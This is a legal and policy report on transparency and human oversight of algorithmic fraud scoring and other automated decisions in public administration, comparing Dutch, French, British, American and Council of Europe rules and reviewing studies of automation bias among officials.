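Dutch campaigners used a human right to stop a secret system called SyRI (System Risk Indication). It let authorities combine up to 17 categories of data, including tax, housing and benefits records. The software gave people points for certain risk indicators and reported those who scored above a cut-off as worth investigating for fraud. The ministry could keep a report for two years, and nobody had to tell the person concerned. The authorities had used SyRI only in what they considered problem neighbourhoods.

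Several civil society groups and two individuals sued the state, with the support of a trade union federation. The state said SyRI used a simple decision tree but refused to disclose the risk model, even to the court, because people could then adjust their behaviour.

The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020) held that the law behind SyRI violated Article 8 of the Convention, the right to respect for private life. The judges agreed that welfare fraud was serious enough to justify linking people's data. But an interference with private life must also be proportionate, and they could not determine whether this one was without seeing the indicators or how the model used them. They could not tell whether SyRI disadvantaged poor people or immigrants, and they did not see how anyone could defend themselves against a report. They also objected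 to the huge range of data and the lack of an independent check before each project. They ruled that the legislation had no binding effect.

Appelman, Ó Fathaigh and van Hoboken (2021), in *Social Welfare, Risk Profiling and Fundamental Rights*, describe this as one of the first times a court had halted an automated system used by welfare authorities under Article 8. The ruling is useful to the tenant because the Convention, unlike the Charter, binds her city even when the city applies purely national law. However, it is a district court ruling, and courts elsewhere need not follow it.

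The SyRI ruling also gave nobody a right to see the model, whereas Civio obtained the code. The judges objected to the lack of insight into SyRI, "or at least" to the lack of other safeguards that could make up for it. A legislature could therefore try to keep a fraud model secret and have an independent body inspect it instead.

### France's duties to explain and to publish

French law has separate duties towards the person affected and towards the public. A 2016 statute, the Digital Republic Act, requires an authority that bases an individual decision on an algorithm to say so in the decision. The person can then ask for four things:

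- how, and how much, the algorithm contributed to the decision
- which data it processed and where they came from
- the parameters and, where appropriate, the weight of each in that person's case
- the operations that the algorithm carried out

Since July 2020, any fully automated decision that doesn't mention the algorithm has been void. A similar rule for decision support would have helped the tenant a great deal.

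Authorities must also publish online the rules of the main algorithms on which they base individual decisions. Bodies with fewer than 50 staff and small municipalities are exempt. The published rules are general, so they don't show what happened in a particular case. Both duties have exceptions, for example to protect the detection of offences. An office could also argue, as under Article 86 of the AI Act, that a fraud score only selects files for checking and is not the basis of a decision.

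The Constitutional Council gave public access a constitutional basis in a 2020 case about Parcoursup, the national platform for university admissions. It relied on the Declaration of the Rights of Man of 1789, which entitles society to hold public officials to account. Universities can use algorithms to help rank applicants, but a statute let only rejected applicants ask about the criteria. The Council upheld the statute on the condition that each university publish its criteria after the admissions round and say how far it had used algorithms.

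### The Dutch and British registers

The Netherlands and the United Kingdom keep central registers of the algorithms that public bodies use. Both registers depend mainly on government policy rather than on a general legal duty.

| | France | Netherlands | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has to publish | Authorities with at least 50 staff, except small municipalities | Ministries, under a political commitment; other bodies can choose to | Central government departments and some of their agencies, under government policy; other bodies can choose to |
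| What they publish | The rules of the main algorithms behind individual decisions | Purpose, legal basis, data, human involvement and risks | Purpose, supplier, role in the decision, human oversight, data and risks |
| Basis | Statute | Mainly policy | Policy |

The Dutch government opened its register in December 2022, and ministries promised to add their high-risk and other influential algorithms by the end of 2025. The register held roughly a thousand entries in 2025, but that total doesn't show how many algorithms were missing. In 2024, the Netherlands Court of Audit asked 70 central government organisations which AI systems they used or were developing. They reported 433, of which only 5% were in the register. The organisations had not assessed the risks of more than half of these systems.

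The British government launched the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) in November 2021, according to Open Government Partnership's *United Kingdom digital governance story*. It is a template with a short summary for the public and a longer technical part. According to Knowledge Hub's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard*, a guide for public bodies, it is most relevant to tools that interact directly with the public or significantly influence decisions with a "public effect". These include tools that support decisions, so the tenant's fraud score would be a clear candidate. But a British city council wouldn't have to file a record, because the policy is mandatory only for central government.

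The government made that change in 2024, after more than two years in which few bodies had filed records. In a joint letter that March, Public Law Project (2024), a legal charity, argued that the non-statutory approach had been ineffective and that Parliament should make filing a legal duty. The new policy took effect slowly, and in January 2025 Parliament's Public Accounts Committee counted only 33 records across government.

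Public Law Project's *Securing meaningful transparency of public sector AI* (2024) proposes a statutory duty to file records and a duty to explain to individuals what part a tool played in their case. The tenant could then learn from the record that the office uses a fraud score, and from the explanation how the score affected her. She could also rely on the statute in court, whereas a missing ATRS record doesn't by itself make a decision unlawful.

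### The Open Rights Group's criticism of British practice

*AI and the Public Sector*, a paper for the Open Rights Group (Mackenzie-Gray Scott, 2026), makes a broader case against the British approach. It argues that public scrutiny of government AI is limited or absent at every stage from design to deployment. People don't know which systems are in use or whether an authority has given one a new purpose. Procurement law has no mandatory rules to ensure that a planned use of AI respects human rights. Courts can rule against individual systems but not against problems that many systems share.

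The paper puts public spending on AI at £3.35 billion across more than 1,500 contracts. Contracts may not give a full picture, since some departments build their own tools. Privacy International's *From Big Oil to Big Algorithm* (2026) reports that officials at the technology ministry describe their work with suppliers such as OpenAI as "collaborations" rather than procurement. A search for contracts alone could miss some of this work.

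Mackenzie-Gray Scott also finds "minimal indication" that AI developers take account of data protection, equality and human rights law. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because if departments publish little, outsiders will see few signs of compliance even where it exists. But the same lack of information makes it hard for the government to disprove the criticism.

The government's account is much more positive. *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025), a post on the official Data in Government blog, describes the standard as internationally recognised best practice and says that openness about where, how and why departments use algorithmic tools is key to public trust. The government also expects large savings from AI. Open Rights Group's *ORG and MPs call for public sector use of AI to be regulated* (2026) cites an official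 estimate of £45–87 billion a year but describes such claims as unproven.

The two sides therefore agree that transparency is important but disagree on whether a policy can secure it. The evidence so far favours the critics, because departments were slow to file records even after the government told them to. However, the paper's main proposals go well beyond publishing records, and include human rights assessments before a system goes into use, regular audits, expiry dates for high-risk systems and an independent regulator that answers to Parliament. Mackenzie-Gray Scott doesn't want to rely on the public to find and challenge harmful systems, and doubts that disclosure alone would always give people a meaningful explanation. That seems right, because an auditor would have to read a technical record that the tenant's neighbours probably wouldn't.

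### Security, gaming and trade secrets

Security is one of three reasons authorities usually give for keeping an algorithm secret. The Spanish court was right that a risk common to all software can't justify withholding all of it. The court also said that outside scrutiny makes programs safer, but this is less certain because it works only if the authority has staff to fix the flaws that outsiders report. A ministry with old software and a small technical team might reasonably show the code only to a few experts under a duty of confidentiality, which the judgment leaves room for.

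The second worry is **gaming**, meaning that people change their behaviour to avoid a flag. How serious this is depends on the inputs. If the neighbouring city published its formula, for example, some people would send in their income declarations on time, which is what the office wants. Others might not report that they had moved or that a relative had moved in. That would make the register less accurate and real fraud harder to find. Inputs from employers or tax records are much harder to manipulate.

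An authority can usually publish a great deal without helping fraudsters. It could state that it uses a risk score, list the types of data and report how often flags are wrong for different groups, while showing the exact weights and threshold only to an independent auditor. The Dutch state was much more secretive, withholding the model even from the judges and offering no independent check instead. *Ligue des droits humains* takes a middle position by letting judges see the criteria used to screen air passengers even when the passengers can't.

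**Trade secrets** are a harder problem for the public than for individuals, because courts must weigh an individual's interest in an explanation in each case. The Spanish court gave copyright little weight largely because the state had written BOSCO itself. The tenant's city bought its software from a company that sells it to other cities, and competitors could benefit from seeing the code, so a court might well reach a different result. But the supplier can hardly claim the number of people the software wrongly flagged as a trade secret, since that is information about the city's own decisions.

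### What source code shows about a trained model

Source code is most informative when programmers wrote the rules by hand, as they did for BOSCO. Spanish law sets the conditions for the discount, so Civio can compare each condition with the code meant to apply it. If the programmers left out a rule for widows, an expert should be able to find the omission.

A trained model works differently because it derives its rules from data. The neighbouring city's program might contain only these two lines:

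> log-odds = a + b × address changes + c × late declarations + d × household changes
>
> if log-odds > 1.10, flag the file

A reader of the code would learn which three inputs the model uses and where the threshold lies. But the values of *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, called the model's parameters or weights, come from training, and programmers often store them in a separate file. In this city *b* is 1.2, so address changes matter most. If *b* were 0 and *d* were 3, the same code would ignore address changes and flag people mainly because someone had joined or left their household, and a reader who had only the code couldn't tell which of the two systems the city used.

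Code that includes the weights can reveal a lot about a simple model. In 2023, the French digital rights group La Quadrature du Net published older versions it had obtained of the model that the national family benefits fund uses to choose households for checks. The code included the weights, so the group could calculate scores for typical families, and it found that a low income, unemployment and living in a poor neighbourhood all raised the score. The fund didn't release the version it was using at the time.

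A reader can learn very little even from the weights of a large neural network, because there may be billions of them and none has a clear meaning by itself. An outsider who can run the model will learn more, for instance by changing only the nationality on a file and seeing whether the output changes. But she would need the results of past investigations to tell whether the people it flags have broken the rules.

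Some faults come from the training data and can't be found by reading the code. If an office had mainly investigated immigrant families, its records would contain more proven fraud among them, and a model trained on those records could learn to flag them more often. An auditor would have to examine how the office had chosen its past cases. The office can't simply publish the case records, because they contain personal data.

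Tools built on an outside company's language model are even harder to check by reading their code. According to Privacy International, the British government's Consult tool, which sorts responses to public consultations, ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The government could publish all the code and instructions it wrote for Consult, and readers still wouldn't know how reliably GPT-4o sorted the responses. They would learn more from a test that compared the tool's sorting of a sample of responses with sorting done by hand.

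## The United Kingdom, the United States and the Council of Europe convention

The EU Charter doesn't apply in the United Kingdom or the United States. Neither country has a written right to good administration, but courts in both reach some of the same results through older rules. English judges ask whether an official knew enough to decide, while American judges ask whether the state gave a person a fair hearing before taking something from them. Both countries have signed the Council of Europe convention on AI, which covers transparency, oversight and remedies.

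### Automated decisions under the UK GDPR

After Brexit the UK kept the GDPR as domestic law and then began to amend it. *The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 6) Regulations 2026* (2026) brought new rules on automated decisions into force on 5 February 2026. In *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, Erskine-Fox describes a shift from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system based on safeguards.

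The new rules are Articles 22A to 22D of the UK version of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016). A decision is solely automated if it involves "no meaningful human involvement", and anyone who assesses this must consider how far the decision relies on profiling. If such a decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person, Article 22C requires the organisation to tell them about it and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest it.

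Under Article 22 of the EU GDPR, a benefits office needs a law that authorises automatic suspensions. The UK version has a comparable requirement only if the decision uses sensitive data. The office then needs either the person's explicit consent, or both a substantial public interest and a contract or law that makes the decision necessary or permits it. Benefit files often record disabilities, so this requirement could matter, but it wouldn't help the tenant if the software used only the address register.

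An automatic suspension could still be unlawful because a computer made the decision. Solicitors Journal's *AI and public law* explains that the person or body given a power by law must normally exercise it, so a court might treat the computer's decision as unlawful delegation. According to Mondaq's *AI and public law*, the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, considers it an open question whether an authority may automate a particular statutory function.

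An official signed the decision, so the tenant's case depends on what counts as meaningful involvement. The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, published draft guidance on this in March 2026. According to the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), a reviewer should assess each decision before it takes effect, have the authority to change it, understand the system's logic and limits, and consider the relevant data. Spot checks aren't enough, and designing the system doesn't count as involvement in its decisions. The official would fail this test because he didn't know why the tenant's score was high, so she would have a good argument that the suspension was solely automated and that all four safeguards apply.

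The first safeguard would give her a better explanation than the letter she received. In *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), the ICO asks organisations to explain the particular decision, including the factors behind it and any use of profiling, without waiting for a request. A general privacy notice isn't enough. But human intervention comes only after the decision, with the same time limits as in the EU, so she could still fall behind with the rent before anyone reviewed her case.

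The ICO's reading of "decision" excludes software that merely applies a simple rule set by a human, such as a list of the payment cards a shop accepts. An office might argue that "suspend every file with an undeclared second adult" is such a rule. Software that used it could then stop payments without the Article 22C safeguards, even when the second adult was only a short-term guest. A fixed formula like Robodebt's might also be excluded. But the ICO also lists tax bills and refusals of housing support among the decisions with legal effects, and simple rules produce many of those, which weakens the argument.

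None of this is settled. The ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) states that the guidance will inform a statutory code of practice, but in November the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a report on online advertising, still described its guidance on AI and automated decisions as "forthcoming". With Parliament's approval, ministers can make regulations that define when human involvement is meaningful. They could write the ICO's strict test into law or accept a much quicker check.

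### What an official must find out: the Tameside duty

English administrative law also applies when a human is clearly in charge. The House of Lords considered how much a decision-maker has to know in a 1976 case unrelated to computers, *Secretary of State for Education and Science v Tameside MBC* (reported in 1977).

A newly elected council in Tameside, near Manchester, dropped its predecessor's plan to end selection at the local grammar schools. It had 783 applications for 240 places and less than three months to choose the pupils, and teachers' unions threatened not to help. The education secretary could overrule the council only if it was acting unreasonably, that is, as no sensible authority would. He ordered it to carry out the old plan, but the House of Lords held that he had no power to give that order.

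Lord Diplock said the court had to decide whether the minister had asked himself the right question and taken "reasonable steps to acquaint himself with the relevant information" to answer it. The minister had shown that selection would be difficult, but not that the council was unreasonable to attempt it. He had apparently never considered whether head teachers would keep refusing to help once he let the council go ahead.

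Lord Diplock decided the case on the first question, but lawyers now cite it mainly for the second, known as the *Tameside* duty of inquiry. The first question may be more useful to the tenant. The official in her case asked whether the score was above 80, but the legal test is presumably whether her household has broken a condition of the benefit. If a court agreed that he had asked the wrong question, she wouldn't have to prove anything about the software.

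The second question matters if the official asked the right question and used the score to answer it. In *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, Samiul Huq (2026) argues that the official must then look beyond the facts of the case to the system itself. (Samiul Huq is not Aziz Huq, who defends well-calibrated machine decisions.) Where AI materially influences a decision, the authority should ask whether the system is suitable for the task and reliable enough for the weight the authority gives its output.

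For a fraud score, this would probably mean knowing:

- what the score predicts
- how often flags are wrong, especially for households like the tenant's
- where the input data come from and how quickly the register removes people who move out

The law firm Browne Jacobson's *AI in local decision making* warns councils that they may struggle to defend a decision if they can't explain the provenance, relevance or quality of key inputs. A council could test the system once and give its officials the results. Each official would then check the facts of the individual case, without needing to read the code.

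The duty is easier to satisfy than this list suggests. In *Plantagenet Alliance* (2014), a case about the reburial of King Richard III, the High Court held that it is mainly up to the authority to decide what inquiries to make. A court intervenes only if no reasonable authority could have thought it had enough information. Paul Craig doubts that this test is strict enough for AI and suggests closer review where fundamental rights are at risk. Samiul Huq thinks the existing test is adequate, because the more an authority relies on a system, the less rational it is to know nothing about the system's reliability.

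The ordinary standard and Craig's approach would probably lead to the same result for an office that had never asked for an error rate. The results might differ for an office that had read a favourable test report from another city but hadn't run its own test. A judge applying the ordinary standard could well accept that report, while a judge following Craig's approach might ask whether the other city's claimants were similar to the office's own.

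A related duty in equality law has already proved demanding. In *Bridges* (2020), the Court of Appeal ruled against South Wales Police over its use of live facial recognition, partly because the force had not done enough to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex. The supplier had kept details of its training data confidential, which the court thought understandable, but it held that the police still had to meet their own duty. A benefits office could expect the same ruling if it cited a supplier's confidentiality as the reason it didn't know whether its software was biased.

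The tenant would enforce the *Tameside* duty by judicial review, in which a court can set aside the suspension. But the office could then make better inquiries and suspend her again. She would also have to know about the score, but a British city council doesn't have to record its tools under the UK transparency standard. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) calls the wider legal landscape "patchy and confused". The committee, which is drawn from both Houses of Parliament, wants a dedicated AI Act and a new regulator. It also objects that technology companies can pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems, which the *Tameside* duty doesn't address because it binds only the authority.

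### The United States: a hearing and the agency's own reasons

The US Constitution forbids the federal government, the states and their cities from depriving anyone of "life, liberty, or property, without due process of law". A benefit counts as property if the law entitles people who meet certain conditions to it. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court held that New York City had to offer welfare recipients a hearing before it stopped their payments. The city had to notify them of its reasons and let them answer in person, and an impartial decision-maker had to state the reasons and evidence for the decision.

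Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, the Court held that a hearing after benefits had been stopped was enough for disability benefits, which don't depend on financial need. Courts now weigh three things: how much the person stands to lose, how likely the procedure is to produce a mistake and how far a further safeguard would reduce that risk, and what the safeguard would cost the government.

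Suppose the tenant's city flags 200 households a month and 60 of the flags are wrong. A ten-minute call to each household would take officials about 33 hours and might keep most of the 60 wrongly flagged families from losing their rent money. The balance clearly favours the call. Housing benefit also goes to people in need, which brings the case closer to *Goldberg*. Federal rules on rent vouchers already require a local housing authority to hold an informal hearing before it ends payments to a family it accuses of breaking the rules.

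Due process doesn't give anyone a right to know that an authority used AI, but a letter that mentioned only "irregularities" would be defective because the tenant couldn't prepare an answer to it. In 2016 a federal court in Idaho also held that the tool the state used to set care budgets for adults with developmental disabilities was so unreliable that it violated due process. The tenant could sue the city in federal court under a civil rights statute from 1871.

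A second rule is that agencies must give the true reasons for their actions and can't make up plausible ones afterwards, as Caputo (2025) explains in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*. Courts check whether an agency gave reasons and considered the whole record of evidence, even when they can't judge whether the result was right. The agency may explain its original ground more fully in court, but it can't switch to a new one. If a federal benefits agency suspended someone's benefits because of a score and later discovered undeclared income, it would have to make a new decision based on that income.

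This rule makes it risky to have a language model write reasons for a decision that an official has already made on other grounds. But it comes from the law on federal agencies. The tenant's city would have to follow its own state's administrative law, which may be similar, and the constitutional duty to state reasons after a hearing.

*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) draws on earlier work by the law professors Ryan Calo and Danielle Citron, who found that automated tools had produced outputs without understandable explanations and left too little of a record for judges to review. Agencies had also in effect changed their rules by updating a model, without inviting public comment.

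### What remains of the White House safeguards

The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) tried to deal with some of these problems in memorandum M-24-10 of March 2024, which set minimum practices for federal agencies using AI that affected people's rights or safety. Abiri treats the memorandum as current, but in April 2025 OMB replaced it with M-25-21 and told agencies to "accelerate the Federal use of AI".

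The new memorandum is less of a break than that phrase suggests:

| | M-24-10 (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Uses covered | AI that affects rights or safety | "High-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for a decision with significant effects |
| Notice to the person | Required when AI contributed to an adverse decision | No separate duty |
| Human review and appeal | Required, with a remedy where appropriate | Timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate |
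| Opting out in favour of a human | Required where practicable | No duty |
| Testing, impact assessment and monitoring | Required | Required |

Review and appeal therefore remain available, but someone who doesn't know that AI was involved is less likely to ask for them. Agencies can also waive the minimum practices in some circumstances. A later memorandum, M-26-04 of December 2025, covers the accuracy and political neutrality of language models that agencies buy, but doesn't restore the duty to notify people.

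Individuals can't normally sue to enforce the memoranda, because these are management instructions within the executive branch. If an agency denied someone the promised human review, their lawyer would do better to rely on due process or on the statute that created the benefit. The memoranda also don't bind cities or states. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, reports that Maryland, Kentucky, Texas and Montana are building their own frameworks, with inventories, impact assessments and human review, so a person's rights under such rules would depend on where they lived.

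### Caputo's proposal for a new administrative record

US federal agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI in their 2025 inventory, 445 of them high-impact. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) argues that the traditional record can't make AI-assisted decisions reviewable. In Caputo's account, governments have long needed expertise to deal with complex problems, but the more expert they become, the less courts and the public can understand them. Administrative law has responded by adding procedures, which have made government slow and even harder to follow. Caputo thinks AI could help outsiders examine large records cheaply, provided that the law changes in three ways.

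A Model and System Dossier would become part of the record for any administrative action that used AI. It would cover the system's purpose, how the agency had evaluated and monitored it, and which version was in use. In the tenant's case, the dossier might show that the supplier designed the score to select files for checking. Her lawyer could then point out that the office had used the score to stop payments, which nobody had tested it for.

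A material-model-change trigger would identify updates that in effect change the rule the system applies. If the supplier doubled the weight given to an undeclared second adult and thousands more families were flagged overnight, the city would in effect have adopted a stricter policy on guests. Under Caputo's proposal, it would then have to follow the procedure for changing a rule. The AI Act's rule for older systems raises a similar difficulty.

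Under **deference to audit**, judges would check that an agency had audited its AI against set standards of quality, fairness and accuracy, instead of trusting the agency's expertise. One audit could support many decisions, so Caputo expects oversight costs to grow more slowly than the number of decisions.

The dossier is the most convincing of the three, because it would supply the information that Samiul Huq wants authorities to have and would put it before a court. Deference to audit is riskier for individuals, because a system can pass a sound audit and still be wrong about the tenant, as a well-calibrated score can. If judges treated a good audit as a reason to look less closely at her case, she could be worse off than under *Goldberg*. The audit should therefore count as evidence about the system, and she should still get a hearing about her household. Audits also face a practical difficulty,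 because by Caputo's own account the federal government is cutting the expert staff who would have to carry them out or check them.

### The Council of Europe Framework Convention

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation with 46 member states, separate from the EU. Its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law is a treaty, so it can bind states, unlike the 2019 guidelines and the OECD's recommendation. It applies to public authorities and to private actors working on their behalf, which would cover both the benefits office and a company that scored claimants for it. For other private actors, each state chooses how to address the risks. States needn't apply the Convention to activities that protect national security, and it doesn't cover national defence.

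Four of its provisions are close to the subject of this report:

- Article 8 requires "adequate transparency and oversight requirements", tailored to the context and the risks.
- Article 14 requires accessible and effective remedies for human rights violations. Where a system can significantly affect human rights, affected people should get enough information, where appropriate, to contest decisions that it made or substantially informed. They must also be able to complain to a competent authority.
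- Article 15 requires effective procedural safeguards where a system significantly affects human rights. States must also seek to ensure, as appropriate, that people know when they are interacting with AI instead of a human.
- Article 26 requires independent and effective mechanisms to oversee compliance with the Convention.

Article 14 would fit the tenant's case well, because "substantially informed" covers a decision by an official who follows a score. She would first have to show that a human right was at stake. In Europe she would have a reasonable case, because the European Court of Human Rights treats a welfare benefit as a possession protected by the right to property if national law grants it as of right. An American tenant couldn't rely on that case law, since the United States isn't a party to the European Convention on Human Rights.

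However, the articles are addressed to states, which must "adopt or maintain measures" and may decide that their existing law is sufficient. The treaty creates no court and no procedure for individual complaints. States report to a conference of the parties on what they have done. British courts don't enforce a treaty until Parliament has put it into domestic law, and American courts would probably treat this one in much the same way. The tenant could at most cite the treaty to support one reading of a national rule.

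The Convention opened for signature on 5 September 2024, and the UK, the United States and the EU signed that day. Canada, Japan and Switzerland followed in early 2025. A state doesn't have to apply the treaty until it has ratified it and the Convention has entered into force. That happens about three months after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three members of the Council of Europe. No signatory had done so by mid-2025. The Council's official public list shows whether a particular government has since ratified it.

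### The suspended benefit under each set of rules

The rules differ most in what triggers them:

| | Who is bound | What triggers the duty | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK GDPR, Article 22C | Public bodies and companies | A significant decision without meaningful human involvement | The person, through the ICO or a court |
| *Tameside* | Public authorities | Any decision under a public power | The person, by judicial review |
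| US due process | Federal, state and local government | Loss of a benefit to which the law entitles the person | The person, in court |
| M-25-21 | Federal agencies | High-impact AI | OMB and the agencies themselves |
| Framework Convention | States that have ratified it, once it is in force | A significant effect on human rights, for Articles 14 and 15 | Mainly other states, through the conference of the parties |

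Article 22C gives the tenant the most information about the software, but she may first have to prove that the official's check was meaningless. The *Tameside* duty applies whatever the official did, but it leaves the office considerable freedom over how much to find out.

American due process would probably help her soonest. If her case is like *Goldberg*, the city has to tell her what it suspects and hear her side before it stops the payments, so she could explain in March that her brother was staying for six weeks. She wouldn't need to know that a score existed, because the city would have the same duty if the official had acted on a neighbour's tip.

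## How well officials oversee AI systems in practice

Many of the rules described so far rely on a person to catch an AI system's mistakes. Experiments and audits suggest that people are often poor at this, though not always in the way lawmakers expect. Some people follow bad advice, and others ignore good advice or accept it only when it fits what they already believe.

### What oversight has to achieve

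Checks by officials protect people only if the officials notice wrong outputs and are free to reject them. They also need to accept the correct ones. Officials who reject the system's flags at random will spare a few innocent claimants, but they will let off more people who have broken the rules.

Suppose that software flags 1,000 benefit files and that 300 of the flags are wrong. An official who catches one wrong flag in ten rejects 30 of them, so 270 people still lose their benefit by mistake. Other officials might do better or worse:

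| What the official does | Wrong flags rejected (of 300) | Right flags rejected (of 700) | Agreement with the software | People wrongly suspended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 100% | 300 |
| Catches one wrong flag in ten | 30 | 0 | 97% | 270 |
| Rejects one file in twenty at random | 15 | 35 | 95% | 285 |
| Finds 50 wrong flags | 50 | 0 | 95% | 250 |
| Finds every wrong flag | 300 | 0 | 70% | 0 |

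An authority can easily count how often its officials agree with the software, but the count alone shows little about how well they oversee it. Two of these officials agree with the software 95% of the time, although one is guessing and the other is doing useful work. The perfect official rejects nearly a third of the flags, and a manager who trusted the software might well think she was being difficult.

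### Green's survey of oversight policies

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 laws, bills, guidance documents, court rulings and manuals from around the world. Twenty restrict solely automated decisions, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. Another 14 stress that officials keep their discretion, and most of these concern American tools that predict reoffending or child neglect. The remaining seven require human involvement to be "meaningful", but none defines the word precisely. The survey includes the Commission's draft of the AI Act but predates the final version.

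Green argues that almost none of these policies rests on evidence that people can do what the policies require. Much of the research he cites concerns automation bias, which can cause two kinds of error. An official makes an error of omission if he overlooks an obvious problem because the software didn't flag it. He makes an error of commission if he follows a flag despite evidence against it, for example by suspending the tenant's payments even though a letter in her file says her brother has moved out. Police in London who used live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as the matches actually were.

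In several places, American judges often wrongly overrode software that recommended releasing defendants before trial, and so kept more people in jail. They also tended to treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score, so letting officials override a system can add bias.

Seeing a score may change how officials decide, even if they don't simply follow it. In experiments with simulated court cases, people who saw a risk score gave risk more weight relative to other considerations, and people often don't notice such a change. An official who sees a fraud score might similarly think more about fraud and less about what happens to a family without its rent money.

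Explanations do not reliably prevent over-reliance on AI systems. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) describes an experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for fictional patients. When the software recommended the wrong drug and gave a simple explanation, the clinicians chose less accurately. Other researchers have found that explanations can reduce over-reliance when the task is hard and the explanation is easy to follow. The content of the explanation probably matters too. If the official handling the tenant's case had learned that the address register had raised her score, he could have checked the entry, whereas a list of weights would have given him nothing to check.

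Green also draws on a paradox that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. An organisation automates a task because the machine does it better than its staff, and then asks the same staff to check that the machine does it properly. Training reduces automation bias but doesn't remove it.

*Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) summarises a review of more than 100 studies by Vaccaro and colleagues. The review found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The losses were in decision tasks, while creative tasks showed gains. Combinations also tended to do worse than the better of the two when the AI outperformed the people, and to do better when it didn't. If this holds for benefits offices, more accurate software could make an official's corrections less useful. But an official with software may still decide better than one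 without it, because the review compared each combination with the better of the two.

#### How oversight can protect a bad system

Green's second criticism is that a promise of human oversight makes a flawed system look safe enough to use. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider a commercial risk score when sentencing, as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this circular, because a score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, and there is no reason to use one that never does.

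Human oversight can also shift blame from the officials who adopt a system to those who oversee its use. Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man after facial recognition software matched him to a suspect. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and the department disciplined the detective and his commander. Yet the chief had said that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The detective should have investigated more carefully, but his superiors had decided to use the software in a largely Black city, even though such systems were known to be less accurate on Black faces.

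Green finds that human oversight is unreliable, though it sometimes works. He cites a study of child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who overrode many of their software's errors.

### The Joint Research Centre's experiment

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, tested whether professionals would correct a biased system. For *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), it first recruited 528 people in Italy and Germany to act as applicants. The applicants had five minutes to add up as many sets of four numbers as they could. They also received a small loan, which tripled in value, and decided how much of the money to repay.

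The researchers used the results to train software that predicted who would do well. A "generic" version, which used gender and nationality, strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. A "fair" version left out both characteristics.

In the summer of 2023, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals chose whom to hire or lend to. Each saw 12 pairs of applicants and earned more if the people they picked had performed well. About a third decided without AI, a third with the fair version and a third with the generic one. The researchers told those using AI which version they had, and warned those with the generic version that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

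The warning made no visible difference, since the professionals were no more likely to follow the fair version than the generic one. But they didn't follow either of them much. Even when the software gave its strongest recommendation for an applicant, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, and tossing a coin would have produced 50%. They would have done better by listening:

| | No AI | Fair AI | Generic AI |
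|---|---|---|---|
| Sums solved by the people they hired | 59.1 | 59.9 | 59.9 |
| Sums solved by the people the AI recommended | – | 61.2 | 64.8 |
| Repaid per 100 lent to the people they chose | 109.1 | 107.2 | 109.8 |
| Repaid per 100 lent to the people the AI recommended | – | 114.9 | 119.8 |

The researchers didn't test the software on a separate group of applicants, so its lead may be somewhat exaggerated. Still, the professionals did no better with AI than without it, and their choices without it were about as good as random ones.

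Although the professionals mostly ignored the software, it affected whom they chose. Without AI they tended to prefer women, and with the fair version this preference disappeared. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a conference paper on the same experiment by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports that with the generic version they preferred men. The longer report finds this reversal mainly among male professionals, and the software's grades for gender had only a marginal effect, so the evidence on gender is fairly weak. The evidence on nationality is clearer. People who used the generic version chose fewer Italians, and Germans still favoured other Germans when they used the fair version.

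The conference paper concludes that the professionals showed aversion to algorithms rather than automation bias. The Commission's news article, EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), makes this easy to miss because it reports that people were equally likely to follow either system but omits how rarely they did so.

The professionals also had little insight into their own behaviour. Those who said they had relied on the AI were no more likely to have followed it, and people rated the two versions as equally fair. A benefits office that asked its officials how much they relied on a fraud score might therefore learn almost nothing about their actual reliance.

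In follow-up interviews, 13 of the professionals explained how they decide at work. They generally put their employer's interests above their own idea of fairness. They wanted clearer guidance on when to override a system, and complained that they never found out whether their decisions had been right.

The experiment only partly reflects the work of a benefits office, because the professionals saw the same six characteristics the software used and couldn't question the applicants. The tenant's official could have phoned her and learned a fact the software didn't have. But the result is a reason for concern when officials review a score only by spending more time on the same information.

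### Evidence from public authorities

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc ran experiments in the Netherlands on a decision about teachers. Participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence. The researchers told some participants that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. Participants followed the algorithm no more than the expert, so the researchers found no automation bias.

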